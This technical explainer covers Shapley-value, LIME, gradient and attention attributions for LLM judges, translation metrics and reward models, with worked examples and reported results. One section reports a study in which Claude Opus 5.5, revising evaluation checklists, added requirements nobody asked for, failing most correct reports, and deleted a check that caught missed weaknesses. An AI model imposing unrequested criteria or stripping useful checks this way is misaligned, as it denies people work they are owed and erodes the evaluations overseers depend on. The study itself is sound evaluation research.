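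*Symmetry* means that two units get the same value if they add the same amount to every subset of the other units. Suppose an answer makes the same point in two statements, and the evaluator gives 0.4 if the point appears at least once. Each statement then gets 0.2, although deleting only one of them doesn't change the score. An evaluator that stops at the first of these statements it finds would produce the same scores as one that processes both, so the Shapley values would also be the same.

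The *null-player* axiom gives zero to a unit that never changes the score, whichever other units are present. A unit that raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others can also average out at zero, so a zero doesn't show that the unit has no effect.

*Linearity* means that when the scores of several evaluators are added, each word's Shapley value for the total is the sum of its values for the individual evaluators. LIME's weights share this property. It doesn't extend to a verdict or a preference probability computed from the scores, and it doesn't imply that an evaluator treats words independently.

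In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied these results to explanations of machine learning models under the name SHAP. They showed that, among linear formulas of the kind LIME fits, only the one whose weights are Shapley values has three properties: it matches the evaluator on the original text, it gives nothing to absent features, and it is *consistent*. Consistency means that if the evaluator changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every context, the unit's value doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third properties.

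Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most methods depend on a reference distribution and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Masking a text and rescoring it is a real intervention on the evaluator's input, so each entry in the table of orders is the effect of one specific edit. But the average of these entries is not the effect of any single edit, and neither the entries nor the average show how the network arrived at the score.

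### The masked text as a point of comparison

The axioms apply to the function v, which the user chooses by deciding what replaces a masked unit. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

In the three-unit example, changing how the explainer masks the citation can reverse the ranking of the claim and the citation, even though the text and the evaluator stay the same. Suppose the explainer replaces the citation with a vaguer one that earns half the credit, instead of deleting it. The claim then adds 0.2 even when the citation is masked, so its value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while the citation's value falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The values now sum to 0.55 because the fully masked text scores 0.25.

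Filling the gaps with likely words creates a different problem. Suppose an evaluator checks only for the word "sincerely" in "Yours sincerely". Given "Yours", a language model will often restore "sincerely", so unmasking "Yours" raises the expected score and "Yours" gets a positive value. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, since "Yours" does affect v, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the evaluator uses the word. With random words in the gaps, "Yours" would get zero. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two approaches are sure to agree only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

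Shapley values also depend on the score assigned to the empty text. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for a reward model's score to use as a training signal. It replaces masked units with blanks and sets the value of the empty response to zero so that the Shapley values sum to the whole reward. In the three-unit example, this would raise the values to about 0.17, 0.27 and 0.37, because the 0.2 that the evaluator gives an empty text would be split equally among the three units. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the amount added to each unit is too. Measuring from the score that the evaluator actually gives the blank text avoids this, because any constant added to all the scores cancels out.

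Shapley values can be negative, unlike the weights in an importance distribution. Cao and colleagues give the example of a generated film review that calls some scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" and then praises a "powerful and moving story". When a sentiment classifier supplies the reward, "moving" gets +4.0, "powerful" +2.2 and "disturbing" −0.5. The most negative value, −1.8, goes to "sit", which shows how hard it can be to divide a phrase's effect sensibly among its words.

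### Shortcuts for longer texts

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of units, which means 8 scores for three units, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. *BMX* (2022), which applied SHAP to learned metrics, used exact values only for sentences of up to seven tokens.

The simplest shortcut is to sample orders at random. One pass through an order, from fully masked to full text, gives one contribution for each unit. In the example, the claim's contribution is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Averaging over 100 random orders therefore gives a standard error of 0.02. For thirty units, 100 orders take about 2,900 queries. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that sampling orders works well for small or nearly linear models, but that regression was much more accurate for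 the decision trees in its tests.

That regression is Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit like LIME's returns exact Shapley values if it covers all the variants, drops the penalty on long explanations and gives each variant S the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the formula to match both exactly. With ten units, a variant gets a weight of 0.1 if it has one unit or nine, and only 0.0014 if it has five. LIME's default kernel all but ignores a text with nine tenths of its words missing. Kernel SHAP gives such a text the same weight as one with only a tenth missing, so its explanations aren't local in the sense of staying close to the original text. With three units, all six partly masked variants get a weight of 1/3, and the fit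 gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 again.

With sampled variants, the axioms hold only on average. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, ran Kernel SHAP with 1,500 sampled subsets and found deviations in its tests of efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. The tests were noisy, so not all of the deviations come from Kernel SHAP.

*Owen values* reduce the computation by grouping the units. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes them as Shapley values computed only from orders that keep the members of each group together. Take the rule from the previous section that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The Shapley values are 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 for each of the other two. If "about" and "everything" form a group, "food" cannot come between them, and this changes the values to 1/2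 for "food" and 1/4 for each of the other two. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the values within a group always sum to the Shapley value of the group treated as a single player, which here is 1/2.

The SHAP software nests groups inside larger groups to form a tree, such as words in phrases and phrases in sentences. According to *ShapBPT* (2026), when it scores a unit, it skips every variant that would split a group in a separate branch of the tree. Cao and colleagues, who use this method, estimate that it takes roughly n² queries for n units, instead of 2ⁿ.

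*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared these Owen values with LIME on three detectors that label texts as human or machine-written. In one test, the researchers mixed sentences from both kinds of text and checked whether the most important word came from the kind the detector named. It did in 69% of cases for Owen values and 55% for LIME, against 57% for random scores. Owen values were also far more stable when the researchers repeated the calculation, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the method uses no random sampling and would repeat a wrong answer just as reliably.

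In a 36-person study, participants tried to predict the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations, and neither method helped much. With Owen values their accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, which could easily be chance. With LIME it fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, yet participants rated LIME's explanations as the most useful. LIME showed only ten words, while the Owen explanations covered every word in the text, which may explain some of the difference in results.

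### Judges that change their answers

The proofs assume that v(S) is a fixed number, but an LLM judge can score the same text differently from one run to the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which axioms still hold in that case. The calculation uses the score of each partly masked text several times, adding it in some places and subtracting it in others. If the score is fixed, these terms cancel and the values sum to the right total, as the efficiency axiom requires. If the judge scores the text afresh each time, the terms no longer cancel and efficiency fails.

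The remedy is to store the first score for each variant and reuse it. This restores all the axioms that the researchers examined and also saves queries. They considered two cheaper methods as well: leave-one-out, and a sliding window that computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while leaving the rest of the text unmasked. The queries below are for ten units and a window of two, and the last column applies each method to the three-unit evaluator, which has no random variation:

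| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Queries | Values of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new score each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Shapley, stored scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 36 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |

The Shapley axioms hold exactly for the stored table of scores, but if the judge is noisy, the table is partly noise. Symmetry and the null-player property are both conditional on the scores that the judge returned. The null-player property, for example, guarantees a unit a value of zero only if the unit never changes those scores, and with a noisy judge even an irrelevant word will change some of them. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 and that one of three units has no real effect. With one stored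 score per variant, that unit's Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.37. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that storing scores can make a model look less random than it is.

Averaging several runs before storing each score would bring the table closer to the judge's expected scores, and the Shapley values would still satisfy the axioms. With 25 runs per variant, the standard deviation in this example falls to about 0.07, but a text with ten units then needs 25,600 queries.

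Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, which suggested diagnoses from lists of four to ten symptoms. They calculated each symptom's importance from how much the answer changed when symptoms were left out. Results with stored scores stayed closest to those of the standard calculation, while leave-one-out results fluctuated with the number of symptoms. The sliding window's results fell between the two, and the computation it needed grew only about linearly with the length of the list.

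### Explaining a long input by its parts

A judge's prompt can run to thousands of tokens, too many for any of these methods to handle or for a reader to take in. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FeatureSHAP, which treats meaningful passages rather than single tokens as the players. They built it for models that write or summarize code, but the design would also suit a judge's prompt, where the players could be the instructions, criteria and evidence.

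FeatureSHAP has three replaceable parts. A *splitter* divides the input, using a language model to cut written instructions into passages and a parser to cut program code into statements. A check confirms that the passages, joined together, reproduce the instructions exactly. A *modifier* deletes some of the passages, and a *comparator* measures how similar the new output is to the original one. For a judge, the comparator could measure the change in score. Grouping 200 tokens into eight passages reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

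The tool builds on *TokenSHAP* (2024), which takes the average similarity over sampled prompts that contain a token, subtracts the average over those that don't, and rescales the results. If all subsets are equally likely, the difference between the averages is the Banzhaf value, so the "SHAP" in the name is slightly misleading. FeatureSHAP also rescales its scores to sum to one, so they show each feature's share of the total but not how much the output changed.

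Vitale and colleagues tested whether FeatureSHAP ignores irrelevant material. They inserted a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into prompts for four models and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average share of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores. In a harder version, they inserted a passage from another programming task, and FeatureSHAP's averages were 0.009 to 0.035. They also asked GPT-5 mini to guess the shares from the prompt and the output, and its averages were 0.014 to 0.031.

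This test is fairly easy to pass. The researchers kept only cases where the insertion made no difference, so the insertion's leave-one-out score is always exactly zero, and leave-one-out, the simplest method, would get a perfect result. The test also can't show whether a method ranks the relevant passages in the right order. In a survey, 37 students, researchers and developers gave the explanations a median of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but they rated faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts seemed most important to them, which measures plausibility instead. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements and ignored the others.

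Even with passages, computation remains a limit. To keep exact calculation feasible, the researchers excluded inputs with more than twelve passages, which would have needed over 4,096 subsets each. The results also depend on how the text is divided into passages, and *Dimensions of Power* cautions that scores from different groupings aren't comparable because each grouping defines a different game.

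### Which check failed the answer?

One common type of LLM judge answers a checklist of yes/no questions about a text and passes the text only if every answer is yes. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the questions rather than the words as the players, so exact Shapley values require no additional queries. Each subset of players is a shorter checklist, and its verdict follows from the answers the judge has already given.

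Suppose a text fails two of four checks, A and B, and we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first of A and B is added, and later checks can't change it. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so A and B get 1/2 each and the other two checks get nothing. By the same reasoning, if a text fails m checks, each is equally likely to be the first of them added and gets 1/m. This assumes that the judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on which others are on the list. When Asgari and colleagues tested this with longer and shorter lists, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed, about as many as when they ran the same list again (0% to 3.2%).

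If humans have labelled many texts as good or bad, one can add up these shares across the texts. A check's *credit* is its total share in failing bad texts, and its *blame* is its total share in failing good ones. The blame summed over all checks equals the number of good texts that the checklist fails.

Asgari and colleagues used this to study the common practice of asking a language model to review and improve a checklist. Their main test used reports on security problems in twelve invented cloud systems, with Claude models as judges and reviewers. The original, hand-written checklists passed 97% of correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 had revised them four times without seeing any labels, they passed 6% in the first run and 11% in a second. The reviewer had added requirements that were never part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem. Total blame rose from 1 of the 36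 correct reports to 34, and all of it belonged to checks that the reviewer had added or rewritten.

Checklists already trained on labelled examples changed in the opposite direction. They included an open question about whether the report had missed any other real weakness. Opus deleted this question in nearly every case, once calling it "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the checklists caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Across all the revisions, reviewers deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had each been the only one to catch at least one flawed report and only two were assigned any blame.

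Shapley credit alone can't show which checks are safe to delete. In a worked example in the paper, one check has a credit of 0.83, but deleting it changes no verdict because other checks fail the same texts. Asgari and colleagues therefore add a leave-one-out criterion, which blocks the deletion of any check that is the only one to catch some flawed text. They use blame to block harmful additions. These rules still didn't protect the open question about omissions from deletion, because each system had only one labelled example of such an omission and the researchers held it out for testing. A check can have zero credit simply because the labelled texts used to score it contain no flaw of the kind it detects.

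Adding a ban on changing any check that came from people or labels worked better, keeping nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The samples were small, with 24 to 36 correct reports per comparison, and the judges and reviewers all came from one model family. But the drift also appeared on two datasets with human labels. In one of them, two rounds of review reduced the pass rate for faithful answers from 71% to 48%.

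## Token importance distributions and human error marks

In the three-unit example, the polite opening, the claim and the citation have Shapley values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Many tools rescale such scores into an importance distribution (non-negative shares that sum to one), which is convenient for colouring words on a screen or dividing a reward among tokens. The simplest method divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. The other common method is the softmax function:

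share of token i = e^(φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(φⱼ/τ)

Here φᵢ is the token's score and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the distribution flatter. With τ = 1, the shares are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

Neither distribution shows whether a word raised or lowered the evaluator's score. If the claim had lowered it by 0.2, the first method would still give the claim a share of 0.33. Softmax would give it 0.25, which looks like the share of a slightly useful word. Adding the same number to every importance score leaves the softmax shares unchanged, so scores of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 also produce 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, even though every word lowered the evaluator's score.

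The total size of the effect disappears too. Dividing by the sum gives the same shares if all the scores are a hundred times smaller. Softmax shares do change with the scale, but a reward model's scale is arbitrary. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. If three words account for the gap in the proportions 1:2:3, softmax with τ = 1 gives them shares of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.68 for Skywork, but 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 for ArmoRM.

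A token's softmax share also depends on the length of the response. In a response of 500 tokens where one token has a score of 1 and the others have 0, softmax gives that token a share of about 0.005.

A high score means different things in different methods. LIME weights and Shapley values are contributions to a quality score, so a translation error should get a low or negative value. Gradient and attention scores usually measure influence in either direction, and researchers expect errors to get high values because they should influence the score most. Anyone comparing these methods has to reverse one group's scores first. Taking absolute values of LIME weights doesn't solve the problem, because words that lower the quality score most would then rank alongside words that raise it most.

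### Scores from inside the network

Anyone with access to the network can calculate token scores from its gradients, attention weights or embeddings, which usually takes much less computation than LIME or Shapley values.

The gradient contains one slope for each number in a token's embedding. Its length, the *gradient norm*, is the fastest rate at which the score can change if the embedding moves slightly. *Gradient times embedding* multiplies each slope by the corresponding number and adds up the results, which estimates how much the score would drop if zeros replaced the embedding. This sum can be zero even when the gradient norm is not. For an embedding of (2, 1) and slopes of (0.3, −0.6), the norm is 0.67, but the sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. *Integrated gradients* refines the estimate by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the real embedding.

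A network has many attention heads, each with its own *attention weights*, so the explainer has to average them or select some. A high weight means information flowed from a token, but it doesn't indicate whether the token raised or lowered the score. Later layers also may not use that information, so one variant multiplies each head's weights by the size of a gradient.

*Embedding similarity* compares each token of a translation with every token of the reference or source and keeps the highest similarity. A low value suggests that the token has no counterpart and may be an error. The calculation doesn't use the evaluator's final score.

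### Finding the wrong words in a translation

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tested many of these methods on machine translation, where experts have long marked individual errors. They reasoned that if a metric gives a translation a low score because of its errors, the words with the highest importance scores should be the ones that people mark as wrong.

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) ran a competition with six teams, described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. The systems had to rate translations without a reference translation and score each word, with high scores for errors. Three or four annotators per language pair also rated each translation and highlighted the words that justified any rating below perfect. A word counted as an error if the majority highlighted it. Agreement between annotators on the translated words, measured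 by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.45 to 0.67.

One machine translation of a Romanian sentence about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians reads "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". Annotators marked "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" as errors. Suppose a method ranks "withdrawal" first, "Austria" second, "20" third and "in" fourth. *Recall at top K* is the fraction of errors that appear among the K top-ranked tokens, where K is the number of errors. Two of the three errors are in the top three here, so the recall is 0.67. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct token. Counting the full stop, there are 24 such pairs and 23 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.96. Random scores give an average AUC of 0.5.

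These are the AUCs for some of the systems and baselines:

| Source of the word scores | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attention weights | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
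| Attention trained on artificial error labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The organisers had reversed the sign of the LIME weights, so a wrong sign doesn't explain LIME's poor results. Bad sentence scores don't explain them either, since on Romanian the quality models behind the LIME baseline and the attention weights each had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings.

A year later, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, tried four methods on one type of quality model. They used translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali, and counted a word as wrong if a professional translator had changed it. For translations rated below 70 out of 100, attention reached AUCs of 0.79, 0.65 and 0.69, and integrated gradients 0.75, 0.66 and 0.66. LIME reached only 0.54, 0.56 and 0.52. A model trained on word labels scored much higher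 than all of them, at 0.88, 0.84 and 0.82. Even so, the word with the highest integrated-gradients score was an error in 84% of the Romanian translations, compared with 36% for random scores.

LIME's poor results may come from deleting words. Deleting a wrong word leaves a gap that can lower the score about as much as the error did, as with "bekamen" under BLEU, so LIME can miss the error. Another possible reason, suggested by Fomicheva and colleagues, is that nobody can identify a translation error without its context. Their other methods score the network's internal state at each word's position after the tenth layer, rather than the words as they enter the network, and that state also contains information about the surrounding words. This helps the methods find errors, but their scores no longer strictly measure the importance of single words.

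Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, extended the tests to metrics that use a reference. They compared COMET-22 with UniTE, a metric that processes the translation together with the source, the reference or both. The error marks came from experts who had annotated news and TED talks translated from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. These are the average AUCs:

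| Method | COMET-22 | UniTE with source and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.582 | 0.606 |
| Attention weights | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.669 | 0.693 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 0.679 | not tested |

Comparing embeddings with the source alone gave only 0.614 for COMET, and combining source and reference gave 0.669, so adding the source did not help on average. Rei and colleagues suggest that such metrics may largely ignore the source in some cases. The scores were far from usable for detecting errors, since COMET's best recall at top K was 0.352.

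The researchers also inserted serious errors into correct Chinese–English translations, creating 2,609 examples with wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed meanings or invented content. These errors were easier to locate from the explanations than ordinary ones, and invented content was the easiest. For wrong names, numbers and reversed meanings, COMET's explanations did worse than UniTE's. Rei and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of COMET, which processes the translation and reference separately and may represent two different numbers almost identically. Other studies had found the same weakness, but the explanations alone don't establish it, because the explanation method could be at fault. Checking whether COMET's score drops when a number changes is a more direct test and doesn't rely on an explanation method.

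### Good marks from a model that gives no scores

An explanation that matches human error marks is plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the evaluator.

COMET is built on XLM-R, a general language model that was not trained to rate translations. When Rei and colleagues calculated embedding similarities to the reference with XLM-R alone, the average AUC was 0.664, barely below COMET's 0.679, even though XLM-R produces no score to explain. Most of the match with human error marks therefore comes from wrong words tending not to resemble anything in the reference, regardless of how COMET uses this information. Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how COMET combines its sentence representations into the final score.

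The winning system in the 2021 competition is an even clearer case. On German–Chinese it found errors with an AUC of 0.85, but its sentence scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.29. If the marked errors had largely determined the scores, the correlation would probably have been higher. Its developers had trained it on word labels made by comparing machine translations with human ones, so the marks were effectively a second output, separate from the scores.

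Researchers can also tune an explanation to human marks without intending to change what it explains. Fomicheva and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best identified errors in development data and used it for the test. This makes sense for an error detector, but the layer that best matches translators' corrections need not be the one that best describes the model's computation.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can match human error marks poorly, like "eight letters" for the evaluator that counts letters. Rei and colleagues found a possible case in COMET. A German translation of a sentence about a couple eating at a dog park had one major error, the verb "griffen" (a literal rendering of "grabbing" in "grabbing a bite to eat"). COMET gave the translation 0.68, low for a metric that averaged 0.86 on this language pair, but the explanation highlighted other words. The researchers consider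 the highlights consistent with the low score even though experts would disagree. They may be right, but the highlights alone don't show whether those words lowered the score.

A good match is still some evidence. If a metric's scores agree closely with human ratings, and people base their ratings on errors, then the metric probably responds to errors or to something that accompanies them, possibly rare words. Fomicheva and colleagues found that the words with the highest importance scores were mostly infrequent when their model predicted low quality and frequent when it predicted high quality. To tell whether a metric responds to errors or to rare words, researchers need to edit one without changing the other, or delete the marked words and check whether the score changes.

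Even with access to the whole network, an exact division of a score doesn't necessarily show what would change it. Nadaf divided a reward model's score among the network's components rather than among words. Each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the numbers whose weighted sum is the final score, so the contributions sum exactly to the score. Nadaf then measured each component's causal effect by swapping its output between the preferred and the rejected response and recalculating the score. Over about 695 pairs, the average rank correlation between contributions and causal effects was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. A component can make a large contribution that others would replace if it changed, or make a small one and still affect everything after it.

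### Asking for the errors directly

Leiter and colleagues note that several competitions on explainable metrics judged explanations only on plausibility. If plausibility is the only criterion, there is little reason to extract error marks from a score. The 2025 WMT competition reported by Lavie and colleagues had a separate task in which systems marked translation errors directly. The systems still had difficulty finding the errors without also marking correct words.

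Some metrics calculate the score from the error marks. A language model lists the errors, and a fixed rule then deducts points for each one, for example one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The list faithfully explains the total because the total depends on nothing else, but it does not explain why the language model marked those words.

*BMX* also calculates a score from word scores, but it gets them by applying LIME or SHAP to an existing metric. It combines the word scores with a power mean,

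M_p = ((φ₁^p + … + φₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

and adds the result to the original score s:

new score = w · s + (1 − w) · M_p

In the paper's example, a metric gives 0.6 to "I have a cat" as a translation of "Ich habe einen Hund" ("I have a dog"). The word scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, with the lowest for "cat", and the source words get the same values. With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, 0.275. With a very negative p, it approaches the lowest score, 0.0. If w is 0.5, the new score is 0.44 with p = 1 and about 0.30 with a very negative p, so p controls how much one bad word matters.

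An explanation can improve the metric it explains, but with exact Shapley values and p = 1 it adds very little. The values sum to the difference between the metric's scores for the full text and the fully masked text, so their average is this difference divided by the number of words. Any further information has to come from how unevenly the score is spread over the words.

Power means require positive numbers, but word scores can be negative, so *BMX* adds the absolute value of a text's lowest score to all its scores. Scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0, with an average of 0.27. If the erroneous word scored −0.5 instead of −0.2, they would become 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with an average of 0.47. With p = 1, a worse error can raise the combined score.

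The results depended strongly on the task. For translation without references, SHAP raised the average correlation of a multilingual BERTScore with human ratings from 0.292 to 0.299, while LIME left COMET at 0.342 and slightly lowered another metric, TransQuest. For ranking summarization systems on the SummEval dataset, LIME raised BERTScore's average rank correlation from 0.309 to 0.431. The researchers chose p and w using about 200 labelled summaries from the same dataset. When they applied those settings to RealSumm, a second summarization dataset, BERTScore improved only from 0.257 to 0.264 and another metric, BARTScore, fell from 0.758 to 0.684. A user who wants the large gains probably needs some human ratings for their own task. Each score can also take up to a few thousand runs of the metric.

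### A reward for each token

Reinforcement learning normally gives a language model one reward at the end of a response, without showing which tokens contributed to it. Importance shares can divide this reward among the tokens. Because the shares sum to one, the token rewards still add up to the original reward, so the best possible behaviour stays the same and only the learning process changes.

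*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* applies softmax to a response's SHAP or LIME scores and multiplies the shares by the reward. It also searches for the best weights for combining SHAP, LIME and attention shares with the original end-of-response reward, using 25 short training runs. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, after a correction for length:

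| Reward | HH-RLHF dataset | UltraFeedback dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME with searched weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention with searched weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The researchers had not expected large gains from explanations alone, and SHAP alone did worse than the ordinary reward on UltraFeedback. Adding attention to the best combination made it worse on both datasets. A comparison with the same shares assigned to random tokens would help show how much of the improvement depends on the explanations being right.

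Softmax also causes a problem when the reward is negative. Suppose a response gets a reward of −6, and its most helpful word has a share of 0.5 while its least helpful word has 0.2. Multiplying each share by the reward gives the most helpful word −3 and the least helpful word −1.2, so the more helpful word gets the larger penalty, even though the word scores still add up to −6. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so negative rewards are common even for good responses.

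In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by explaining a verdict instead of a score. An LLM judge reads a response and answers "True" or "False" to whether it meets a criterion. For each criterion with the answer "True", they calculate gradient times embedding for every response token, taking the gradient of the log probability of "True". They then use softmax to turn these values into shares and multiply each share by the criterion's weight. If the criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, the tokens that contributed most to the "True" verdict get most of the penalty, as they should.

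Computing the gradients for one verdict takes a single backward pass through the judge, whereas LIME would need many queries. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so no stronger model supplies the feedback. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method scored 3.8 points higher than RuscaRL, the strongest baseline, on medical questions from HealthBench. On research questions from ResearchQA, it scored 55.0 against 53.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, compared with 65.9 for ordinary training with one reward per response. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded the answers in these tests.

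The method requires a judge whose weights are available and whose verdict is a single token. Its formula uses the same kind of linear approximation as the token rewards of Wu and colleagues, but with an embedding of zeros as the baseline instead of the padding token. The zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word. Zhang and colleagues chose zeros for simplicity and note that other baselines are possible.

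### Every possible one-token answer

All the methods so far explain the score of a given text, so they can't reveal how an evaluator treats words that the text doesn't contain. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a single-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring about 256,000 responses for each model based on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for each based on Llama 3.

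The result is a distribution of scores rather than an importance distribution. Each number is the actual reward for a complete response, and the numbers don't sum to one. The description is complete for this prompt and response length because it uses no masking, sampling or linear approximation.

The ten models used very different scales. Their average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and seven were below zero. In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Two models from the same developer differed in which words they scored highly. The one based on Gemma 2 put several forms of "love" near the top, along with "sonder", the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one based on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" higher. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of program code, but "homosexuals" was also among them and scored lower than "jihadists".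 Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is training data in which words for minorities appear mainly in rejected responses.

The models don't treat "best" and "worst" as simple opposites. When each word replaced "greatest" in the prompt, many tokens scored badly on both versions, and some, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both.

The researchers also tested whether common English words get higher rewards, and found that they did in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this, so the researchers repeated the regression with each word's emotional tone included. The effect was then statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". For "best", word frequency and positive tone overlap so much that whether the reward models appear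 to favour common words depends largely on which variables the regression includes.

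## Linear models of an evaluator's scores across many texts

A *global linear surrogate* is a linear formula that predicts an evaluator's scores across many texts. Christian and colleagues fitted one when they regressed rewards on how common and how positive each word is. LIME uses the presence or absence of single words as inputs, while a global surrogate uses properties that people can understand and that every text has to some degree, such as length, politeness or similarity to a reference.

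To build one, a researcher measures p properties of each text, collects the evaluator's scores and finds the coefficients that minimise the squared errors in

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p + error

The *coefficient* βⱼ is the predicted difference in score between two texts that differ by one unit in property j and match in all other measured properties. Because properties come in different units, researchers usually standardise both the properties and the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.3 for length then means that a text one standard deviation longer than another is predicted to score 0.3 standard deviations higher, other measured properties being equal.

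*R-squared* measures the fidelity of the formula:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the evaluator's score for text i, ŷᵢ is the formula's prediction and ȳ is the average score. If the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the predictions are 3, 3, 7 and 7, the squared errors sum to 4 and the squared distances from the average sum to 20, so R² is 0.8. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of 0. A high R² doesn't prove that the evaluator uses the measured properties. For example, the number of commas could predict the scores of an evaluator that rewards only length.

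### What a translation metric responds to

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, applied this method to learned metrics. For a reference x and a translation y, they fitted

metric(x, y) = α · sem(x, y) + β · syn(x, y) + γ · lex(x, y) + δ · morph(x, y) + ε

The four factors describe how similar the two sentences are in meaning, syntax, vocabulary and morphology (grammatical forms such as tense). Each needs its own measurement:

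- **Meaning** is a human rating. For translations from the WMT competitions of 2015 to 2017, people had rated how adequately each one expressed the meaning of the reference.
- **Syntax** comes from a parser, which draws each sentence as a tree of words that depend on other words. The score is 1 minus the number of edits that turn one tree into the other, divided by the total number of words. Two edits between sentences of six and four words give 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
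- **Word overlap** is BLEU calculated on single words, so word order has no effect.
- **Morphology** is the similarity of averaged word embeddings, after an adjustment that moves words with the same grammatical tags closer together. Kaster and colleagues acknowledge that these embeddings still contain other kinds of information.

These are the standardised coefficients on the WMT data for three metrics. MoverScore is closely related to BERTScore, and BLEURT is trained on human ratings.

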